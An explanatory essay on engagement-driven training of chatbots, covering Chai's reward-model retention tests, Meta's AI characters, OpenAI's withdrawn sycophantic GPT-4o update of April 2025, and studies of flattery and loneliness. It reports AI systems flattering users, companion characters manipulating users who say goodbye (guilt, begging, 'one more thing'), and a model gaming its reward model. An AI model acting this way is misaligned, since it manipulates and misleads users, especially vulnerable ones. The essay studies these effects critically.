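A companion app is a chatbot sold as a friend, partner or character. People will put up with a curt coding assistant if its code works, but apps such as Character.AI, Replika and Chai offer little besides conversation, so their income depends on whether users want to keep talking.

Companion apps have a large audience. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a national survey in which about three-quarters of US teenagers had used one. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of 20,000 queries a second for Character.AI, about a fifth of Google Search's volume. Chai takes in over $100 million a year with about 15 staff, according to its press release *Conversation with CHAI AI* (PR Newswire, 2026).

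### Chai's live test

Chai users choose a name, a picture and keywords such as "bubbly" to create characters that other users chat with (*The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework*, 2023). The company also published a live test that linked training on users' behavior to retention (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, 2023). The researchers started from GPT-J, a small open model that Chai had tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue made it bland. The paper is a rough draft with placeholders for some numbers, but it explains the method clearly.

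The team had 50 million partial conversations and needed to know which replies had engaged people. Paying staff to judge them would have been slow, so it took labels from what users did:

- **Kept talking.** A reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of messages after it. Requiring two messages worked better than requiring one.
- **Retried.** A reply counted as a failure if the user pressed the button that generates a different one.
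- **Gave stars.** The app asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars.

The team then trained a reward model on these labels. It reads the last 256 tokens of the conversation, including a possible reply, and estimates the probability that the reply would earn the good label:

*R*(reply) = *P*(good label | conversation so far, reply)

The chatbot itself stayed the same. For every message, it wrote four different replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score. In an invented example, a user writes that a friend has stopped answering their texts:

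| Draft reply | Score |
|---|---|
| "That sounds hard." | 0.58 |
| "Ask her whether something is wrong." | 0.63 |
| "You deserve a better friend." | 0.74 |
| "I think I know why she's doing it..." | 0.81 |

The app sends the last reply, although the chatbot has no information about the friend. Flattery is secondary here, because a reward model trained this way gives higher scores to whatever keeps people writing.

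Choosing each reply from 16 drafts instead of four lengthened conversations by another 13.6%, but it also quadrupled the computing required. Irvine and colleagues kept to four, partly because adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

Chai tested each reward model against the same chatbot without one. Most tests ran for about twelve hours and compared average conversation length. For the most promising versions, the team assigned new users to groups of at least 10,000 and tracked how many were active on each of the next 30 days.

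A reward model trained on 12 million labels for continued conversation made conversations 51% longer, compared with 21% for one trained on the same number of retry labels. The paper's abstract gives a maximum gain of 70%, but the largest figure in its tables and text is about 54%. These averages leave out conversations of more than 100 messages, because a few huge ones would have distorted them, so they are of little use for understanding the heaviest users. On one day in October 2022, half of all conversations had ten messages or fewer, while one in a thousand had more than 5,000.

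The 30-day test compared three smaller reward models:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The abstract presents the 30% gain in retention as the result of 70% longer conversations, but the version that achieved it lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. Predicting retries barely lengthened conversations, yet it raised retention twice as much as predicting whether people would keep talking. Combining the two labels may not have helped much, since the error ranges for the last two rows overlap. A company that wants people to return may gain more from avoiding replies that annoy them than from lengthening each conversation.

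The star ratings also suggest that Chai learned more from the replies users rejected than from those they praised. Users gave four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, so a top rating carried little information. A reward model that predicted four-star replies lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. One that predicted three stars or more, and so mainly avoided bad replies, lengthened conversations by 9.8%.

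It is unclear how much of this has to do with flattery. Irvine and colleagues scored replies for engagement and didn't measure whether the highest-scoring ones agreed with users more often. A model as small as GPT-J writes a lot of muddled text, and the reward model may have helped mostly by discarding it. The paper also gives only relative gains. For example, if 10 of every 100 new users would have been active on day 30 anyway, the best version would have raised that to 13.

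Chai also didn't tune anything to individual users, who all shared one reward model. But the model's input included the latest part of each conversation, so it could favor different replies for a lonely user and a bored one. Adding a short user profile to that input would have cost Chai little. More data helped more than a larger model, since ten times as many labels improved conversation length by about 11 percentage points and a reward model ten times larger improved it by only five.

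### Engagement training since then

Chai next looked for a way to hold people's attention with less computing. In *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the app picked one of three small models at random to write each reply. Each model's input included the other models' earlier replies in the conversation. Each model alone was less engaging than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5, but the mixture beat GPT-3.5 on engagement and retention with about a twentieth of the computing. Lu and colleagues credit the variety of the replies, which can keep users without flattering them. In a 2025 press release, Chai advertised higher day-30 retention from training on users' preferences and named personalized AI as its focus for that year.

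*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), published by Meta, gives a fuller account of the same kind of training, covering 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Staff picked the more engaging of two replies, and Meta trained its main reward model on those choices. Two other models, which predicted whether a user would write again within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, helped select training examples.

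Seven of the eight versions Meta released publicly raised engagement in seven-day A/B tests. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much active users engaged with them. The tests were too short to measure long-term retention, and none of the main quality metrics Nie and colleagues list covers users' wellbeing.

Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, while the share that lectured the user fell from about 25% to under 18%. One would expect this change if users reward approval, but it isn't a measure of sycophancy, because a cheerful reply can still correct someone. Accuracy on a standard test of difficult math problems also fell, from 68.0% for the general-purpose model that Meta had started from to 50.5% for the last version before the public launch. Any heavy training on casual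 chat might have caused this drop, whether or not it aimed at engagement.

The reward model preferred version 12's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate, and the new replies contained many more emojis. Yet engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Meta concluded that the model had learned to score well on the reward model rather than to please people, and afterwards tried to keep the preference rate below 65%. Users seem to tire of excess, which fits Naveed and Fain's finding that extra sycophancy didn't raise an ordinary model's ratings.

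### Holding on to users who say goodbye

An app can also prolong a conversation without making it more enjoyable. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what happens when users say goodbye. Between 11% and 23% of conversations in their three datasets included a farewell, and farewells were more common in long conversations.

In one study, GPT-4o posed as a user of six popular companion apps, exchanged four messages with a character and then said it was leaving. Two researchers read 200 responses from each app and counted a response as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss or ignored the goodbye.

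The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced no such responses. The other five apps all sold premium features, and three also carried ads.

This pattern suggests that a company's aims affect how its app behaves, but it doesn't show how. Chai had published an account of its engagement training, yet it had the lowest rate of the five. Some of the clinginess may come from the characters, many of which users write themselves, or from the fiction that models learn from. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether training or developers' instructions produce it, and whether the companies know how common it is.

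To measure the effect, the researchers asked 1,161 adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five lines based on the apps' responses. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, which used a plainer neutral farewell, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, imagined that they used the app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

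| Companion's response to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in the story) | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8 |

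All five lines kept people longer than the neutral farewell did. Begging, demanding and grabbing also made people significantly more inclined to quit the app, so a company that used them would gain a minute of attention but run a higher risk of losing a customer. Hinting at one more thing to say worked best and didn't detectably make people more inclined to quit. A company that optimized for both session length and retention would probably choose that line.

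Curiosity, rather than enjoyment, explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other lines. In a sample of participants who wrote back, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely, as if they might hurt the companion's feelings. A company measuring engagement would count all of these messages as a success.

These responses don't flatter users by endorsing bad ideas, and they don't depend on personalization. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15. A version that drew on a user's memories might work better, but the experiments didn't test one. They also covered only a single goodbye from paid participants. Someone who hears "one more thing" every night may start ignoring it or delete the app.

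### Relief from loneliness

The strongest argument for companion apps is that some lonely users feel better after using them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, reports experiments in which a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, journaling or talking to a task-focused assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief was temporary and came from feeling heard. De Freitas, who led the farewell study, also led earlier work that reached the same conclusion.

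In a longer trial, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), 296 first-semester university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI friend or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with the AI friend reduced loneliness no more than keeping the journal did.

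The review notes two weaknesses in what appears to be the same trial. Students paired with a person had briefly met that person beforehand, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. A chatbot with good memory might do better, which would be a real benefit of personalization. Many lonely people also have no willing stranger to talk to, so their alternative to a chatbot is no conversation.

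A product built for wellbeing can help a little over a longer period. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomized trial at several universities, loneliness fell over the semester among students with and without an AI wellbeing tool, but very slightly faster among those who had it (a standardized effect of 0.03). Chai's users report larger benefits. *Social AI Improves Well-Being Among Female Young Adults* (2023) surveyed 5,260 of them and found that they linked the app to better mental health, but people whom the app had harmed or bored would mostly have stopped using it before the survey.

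### Does heavy use make people lonelier?

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the best-known trial of extended chatbot use. Fang and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

In a four-week trial of ChatGPT, participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, socialized less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for each person's starting levels. But participants chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use. On average, loneliness and socializing both fell slightly during the trial. Because there was no comparison group that didn't use a chatbot, the researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT caused either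 change.

The randomized part of the study gives less cause for alarm. People assigned the expressive voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text, yet at equal amounts of use they were less lonely and less dependent. That advantage shrank among heavy users. People assigned personal topics were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their topics freely. Most participants had never used a companion app, and five minutes a day is very light use for such apps.

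Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept using chatbots intensively, confiding in them or treating them as companions had lower wellbeing at the second survey, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person. The associations were small, and nearly two-thirds of the original group had dropped out. The second survey measured chatbot use and time with people together, so it can't establish which changed first.

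The risk may be concentrated among people who have few others to turn to. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes research in which users with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions reported lower wellbeing. These people also have the most to gain from a companion that works. The trials described here recruited adults and university students, so they don't show how companions affect younger teenagers, whose families have brought some of the lawsuits against Character.AI.

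The best evidence on whether chatbot use increases loneliness comes from taking chatbots away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants and blocked their access, one group for two weeks and the other for a day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. Two weeks after the experiment, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered the follow-up. General wellbeing and mood didn't change significantly.

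Flattery is not the obvious explanation, since 84% of these participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some said that when they stopped using it, they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead. The heaviest daily users didn't benefit more from stopping than others, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that each extra minute of use makes people lonelier. People with the oldest accounts benefited most, perhaps because they had gradually stopped asking other people for help.

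None of these studies compares a companion trained for engagement with one that isn't. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest by varying sycophancy itself, and found that it slightly lowered people's satisfaction with human company. A developer might never see such harm in its retention figures. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, the people who used Character.AI most intensively at the start were the most likely to be using it a year later.

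## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI sells ChatGPT as a general assistant, not a companion. In April 2025, though, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that it had trained partly on records of which replies people liked, the kind of data Chai had used. This training led the model to praise users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

The update gave everyone the same new model, so its level of flattery wasn't tuned to individual users and had to suit hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on later New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and some anonymously. It adds details that OpenAI's posts leave out, and it is hard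 to reconcile with them on one point.

### The version that won the test

OpenAI had changed GPT-4o to suit users' preferences before. In August 2024, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it released an update that users tended to prefer, though it couldn't say exactly how the new answers differed. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience-measurement company in early 2023, and that some colleagues asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

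For the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, picked the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety, and ran A/B tests. Staff called the winner HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Their article gives no figure for either difference. OpenAI said only that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

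The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH by hand in what the company calls a "vibe check". A member of the team told the reporters that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going, and it validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI describes a weaker warning. It says that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, but that some worried more about the change in tone and style and some felt the model was slightly off. Both accounts could be true if the testers wrote vague reports but spoke more plainly on Slack. If the employees are right, though, OpenAI overruled a specific diagnosis rather than a hunch. The company says it launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and that this was the wrong call.

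### One weekend

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. In the release note, OpenAI described better problem-solving in science and math, changes to when ChatGPT saves memories, and a "more proactive" style, but didn't mention user ratings. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality.

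Users soon began baiting the chatbot. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that one user asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, and that ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realized. When another user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, which worried the company more than the compliments did.

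Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

### How user ratings tipped the balance

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a mix of reward signals, and the April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't explain in its post what the main signal measures or how much weight the ratings had.

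An invented example shows how this could happen. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the model drafts one honest answer and one flattering one. The main signal gives them 80 and 65 points out of 100, while users' ratings give them 50 and 80. If the ratings have weight *w*, the total is

score = (1 − *w*) × main signal + *w* × user ratings

Suppose also that memory lets the flattering answer mention the user's past successes, which raises its rating from 80 to 95 but doesn't change the honest answer's rating.

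| Change to the training | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (*w* = 0) | 80 | 65 |
| Memory only | 80 | 65 |
| User ratings only (*w* = 0.3) | 71 | 69.5 |
| User ratings and memory | 71 | 74 |

The flattering answer scores higher only when both changes are made, and training then makes similar answers more likely. Without memory, it would score higher only if the weight on ratings exceeded one-third.

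OpenAI's explanation is similar. It had tested several changes separately, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial. It says the changes may have made the model more sycophantic when combined. It is more cautious about memory, which it has seen worsen sycophancy in some cases but not in general. Controlled experiments have since tested memory on its own.

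The Times puts more of the blame on the ratings. It reports that several teams examined HH and found that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* calls this reward hacking, in which a system learns to raise its score without doing what its designers wanted the score to measure. The ratings still had some use. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which fits Chai's experience of learning more from rejected replies than from praised ones.

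### Why the A/B test missed it

OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and usage patterns. The company had just trained the model to earn better ratings, so it was checking the result partly with the measure it had trained on. In the invented example, the flattering answer would beat the honest one by 95 to 50 in a test that counted only ratings, even though the main signal scored the honest one higher.

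OpenAI also says it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may like praise at first but find it irritating after a few weeks, and an A/B test has to run long enough to detect that change.

Severe harm to a few people can also be invisible in an average. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died, including Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents later sued OpenAI. These cases weren't confined to the weekend of HH, but some of the people came back daily for hours at a time, which counts as success on a retention metric. After it released a safer model in August, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test group of 10,000, that would be about seven people,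 too few to noticeably change an average.

The test probably also missed a loss of trust that appeared only after the launch, because an experiment on isolated users can't measure it. A person in an A/B test sees praise for their own idea and may believe it. Once everyone had HH, people could compare screenshots and see that it praised almost anything, so they had little reason to believe its compliments.

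OpenAI's other tests didn't fill the gap, because none of those it ran before releases tracked sycophancy.

### The version that came back

OpenAI said that the restored version, which dated from late March and which employees called GG, had "more balanced behavior". Altman had complained on X that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of those updates. They say OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in math, science and coding. The Journal's reporters also describe the March version as sycophantic.

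This makes it unlikely that the new thumbs signal was the only cause. People involved in GPT-4o's training told the Journal that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of answers and trained updates on their choices. Withdrawing HH removed the thumbs signal, but OpenAI had already shaped the remaining model with those choices. The same people said that colleagues credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

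OpenAI's release notes list no further change to GPT-4o's personality before August. So for more than three months, hundreds of millions of people used a model that still flattered them, though less absurdly than HH, and there was no second backlash.

### GPT-5 and the complaints that it was cold

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It validated users less than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. When Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists compared the two models that October, they found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

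OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o at the same time, and some users protested that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend. The company quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Altman told reporters at a dinner that OpenAI would try to let people use ChatGPT as they wanted, but not to the point of accidentally exploiting people in fragile mental states (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI (2026) says that these users needed time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. They didn't say they wanted flattery, and #keep4o, a campaign to save the model, rejects the description of it as excessively flattering. One man told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide and encouraged him to repair his relationship with his parents. Warmth of that kind is sycophancy only if it compromises the advice, but users who miss a model can't easily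 tell whether they miss its warmth or its sycophancy, and a company can't easily tell by counting their complaints.

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all OpenAI staff, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. He wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That same month, Altman announced that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that ChatGPT could be more of a friend again.

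OpenAI could have met its growth target without flattering users, by making the product faster or more capable. Its spokesperson, Hannah Wong, repeated to the Times the company's position that return visits show ChatGPT is useful. HH complicates this defense because, if the four employees are right, people returned more often to a version that OpenAI soon judged too sycophantic to keep.

In December, Altman went further and declared a "code red". *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he wanted the company to pause side projects such as its video generator for eight weeks. *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* (Tangermann) adds that Altman's memo called for "better use of user signals" and for reaching the top of LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. Tangermann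 infers that this will make the models more sycophantic, but "better use of user signals" could equally cover users' complaints about wrong answers.

It is unclear whether OpenAI met the October target. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports record daily and weekly user numbers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT missed a separate goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, and that keeping subscribers remained a challenge.

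### The end of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but kept it available to outside developers. The company said publicly that it did so because only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and newer models included what people liked about it. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that another reason was that OpenAI had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the removal, including one that demanded that Altman retire instead of the model.

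The 0.1% figure understates the demand. Fortune (2026) estimates that it represents about 100,000 people, and the Journal's reporters estimate possibly several hundred thousand. All of them paid at least $20 a month and had to pick GPT-4o from a submenu for each new chat. If one user in twenty had a plan that included GPT-4o, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it, which is still a small minority. Most people accepted the less validating default, or at least didn't dislike it enough to switch models.

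### Did metrics or the market decide?

OpenAI arguably put retention metrics ahead of human judgment. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogged about OpenAI's account of the episode in May 2025, thought the company's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI largely agrees, and promised to block future launches if such checks raise concerns, even when the test results look good. The Code Orange memo suggests that the pressure to improve such metrics returned within six months, although the evidence comes from unnamed employees, who may be more critical of the company than colleagues who didn't talk to reporters.

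The other reading is that flattery provoked a market backlash within a weekend. The most vocal users hated HH, and their mockery got it withdrawn after the Model Behavior team's warning had failed to stop its release. That is good evidence that a company can't flatter everyone without limit. Similarly, engagement with Meta's AI characters fell among active users when a new version used too many emojis.

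But the market reading explains only HH. OpenAI's punishment was public embarrassment, and neither the company nor the reporters say that people cancelled subscriptions or used ChatGPT less that weekend. GG stayed for months without a comparable protest, and Turley, the head of ChatGPT, worried about the model that flattered less. Users seem to have punished flattery that looked ridiculous in a screenshot, while milder flattery, which a user might mistake for good judgment, did the company little harm that outsiders could see.

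The metrics reading doesn't explain everything either. A company that cared only about daily use probably would not have replaced GPT-4o with a less validating model, or retired it over the objections of paying customers. Retention seems to have influenced decisions most in the days before HH's release, when the harm was still vague, and less once lawsuits and news reports had made the harm concrete.

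### Letting users choose the tone

OpenAI's lasting response was to let users choose ChatGPT's personality instead of looking for one that suited everyone. Its first post about HH promised a choice of several default personalities, and by September 2026 it offered six alternatives to the default style: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* describes the separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emojis that OpenAI added in December 2025. These controls are still in place in December 2026. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* gives the example of a user asking for job interview tips. The warmer ChatGPT opens with "You've got this", while the cooler one starts with advice on researching the company.

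In principle, these settings separate warmth from agreement. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether they are overthinking a message that has gone unanswered for an hour. The Friendly reply is that they probably are, and that this isn't a moral failing. The Efficient reply is that they are assuming intent from silence. The verdicts are much the same, and the replies differ only in how much comfort they offer. But OpenAI chose these examples, and the question is easy. A harder test would be how ChatGPT answers a user who has selected the warmest settings and has already put their savings into a bad plan.

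OpenAI has also kept changing the default, making it more conversational in January 2026 and more measured in February. In March it cut back on teaser phrases such as "You'll never believe…", which resemble the "one more thing" that kept people talking to companion apps in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. This may have reduced engagement. In May, a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, began drawing on more of each user's context, at first for some paying subscribers, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). OpenAI also said that the model made 52.5% fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes questions in fields such as medicine and law, so personalization and accuracy improved in the same release.

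A menu is a more honest form of personalization than a model that infers who likes praise, because users can see the setting and change it. But it may weaken the protection that worked in April 2025, when people who disliked HH complained so loudly that OpenAI replaced it for everyone. Users who find ChatGPT too gushing can now turn down its warmth, so they have less reason to post screenshots that would pressure OpenAI to change the default for everyone else.

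## Experiments on whether users want flattery

OpenAI's A/B test of HH couldn't isolate the effect of flattery, because the update changed other things too. Two large experiments reported in 2026 instead gave people the same model with different instructions about how much to agree with them. Their results seem to conflict. In one, people preferred a chatbot that took their side in a quarrel, but in the other, people liked a chatbot slightly less when its instructions made it more flattering.

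### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

Myra Cheng of Stanford and colleagues published the final version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* in *Science* in March 2026. They first compared 11 AI models with human advisers, using 3,027 requests for personal advice that Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. They recorded whether each reply expressed approval of what the person had done or planned to do.

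They report that the models approved "49% more often than humans", which must mean a gap of 49 percentage points, not a relative increase. Their chart puts the human rate at 39% and labels each model with its difference from that rate. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, which reproduces the chart, gives differences from 38 percentage points for Mistral-7B to 55 for one of Meta's Llama models. Even the lowest model therefore approved 77% of the time, while a relative increase of 49% would put the average at only 58%. On average, the models approved about 87% of the time, more than twice as often as people did.

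These rates count only replies that explicitly approved or disapproved, because the graders couldn't reliably tell tacit approval from neutrality. For the typical model, that left 885 of the 3,027 requests. So the models nearly always approved when they took a clear side, but they usually didn't take one.

The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models' replies sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average, ranging from 18% for Google's Gemini to 79% for Alibaba's Qwen. One writer had hung bags of trash on a tree because the park had no bins. Reddit users replied that visitors to parks without bins should take their trash home, while GPT-4o's reply called the intention to clean up commendable. The team ran the tests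 between March and August 2025, so these models are now old.

Three experiments with 2,405 American adults then tested how such approval affects people. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of these posts and read an AI reply that either defended them or criticized them. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after flattery than after criticism.

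| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the quarrel. After a critical reply, 75% of them apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after a flattering one.

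Even so, people rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the AI more. They were also 13% more willing to use it again for similar questions, a difference of about 0.6 points out of seven in the live chat. Neither a machine-like tone nor being told that the reply came from an AI weakened the effect on their judgment. Few seem to have noticed the bias, and users who can't tell flattery from impartial advice have no reason to leave because of it. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 7% of those who got the flattering AI called it objective or unbiased in their written comments, about the same as the 8% for the critical AI.

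In Ibrahim and colleagues' choice experiment, 54.6% of people picked the sycophantic chatbot. They were more likely than the others to say that the chatbot they picked understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Yet 228 other people, asked what they wanted when seeking advice, valued understanding and validation much more from friends and family than from AI. People may not go to a chatbot for flattery but may still choose a flattering one after trying it.

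Flattery might also make friends seem less appealing by comparison. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 592 people discussed a personal problem with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot, then imagined raising it with someone close to them. The sycophantic chatbot's users expected to need more effort to make that person understand, and were more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough. Both effects were small (0.18 and 0.26 standard deviations).

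### Approval in ordinary use

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might be weakening users' control over their own beliefs and choices. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it passed firm moral judgment on someone who wasn't there, or wrote personal messages that the user seemed to send word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for this harm.

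One would expect that pattern if users reward flattery. But these conversations were not randomly assigned, and someone who brings a painful breakup to Claude may rate any sympathetic answer highly.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* finds a weaker link between flattery and user preference in three public collections of human choices between AI answers. In two of them, including Chatbot Arena, where real users vote on answers from competing models, the preferred answers were only slightly more likely than the rejected ones to contain inappropriate agreement. In the third, there was almost no difference. People did often prefer validation when the user's claim was valid, so some of the apparent demand for flattery may be a reasonable preference for being told one is right when that is true. A model trained on such choices could still learn more generally that agreement earns approval.

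### A more flattering chatbot that people liked less

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested 30 decisions that economists often study, such as dividing money with a stranger, investing savings or estimating a tax bill. About 1,500 American adults each made ten of these decisions, first saying which way they were leaning. Each participant made some decisions without AI, some after a chat of about three minutes with a standard chatbot, and some after a chat with a version told to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning".

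The standard chatbot already favored the user. Of the arguments it raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning, and in the more sycophantic version this rose to 77%. If people took this advice at face value, those leaning in opposite directions would move further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore measured

gap = average choice of people leaning up − average choice of people leaning down

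In the decision about sharing $3 with a stranger, for example, people leaning up wanted to send a substantial amount and people leaning down wanted to send little or nothing. The table gives the results across all 30 decisions, measured in standard deviations of the choices people made without AI.

| Condition | Shift among people leaning up | Shift among people leaning down | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
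| No AI | – | – | 1.03 |
| Standard chatbot | −0.11 | +0.10 | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | −0.01 | +0.02 | 1.00 |

The standard chatbot moved the two groups 0.22 standard deviations closer together, closing about a fifth of the gap. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the standard chatbot to widen the gap. The more sycophantic version left the gap about the same size as it was without AI.

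A smaller gap doesn't always mean better decisions, because a generous person and a thrifty one may both be right about how much to give away. But for questions with a correct answer, the standard chatbot also reduced people's errors, by 0.12 standard deviations. It leaned towards the user's view but still raised facts and objections the user had missed.

After each chat, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted to use it or a different one for a future decision. The researchers honored this choice for a random 1% of participants, which gave people some reason to answer honestly. Half the chats used GPT-4o and half the newer GPT-5.2, so the results also show how much people cared about having a better model.

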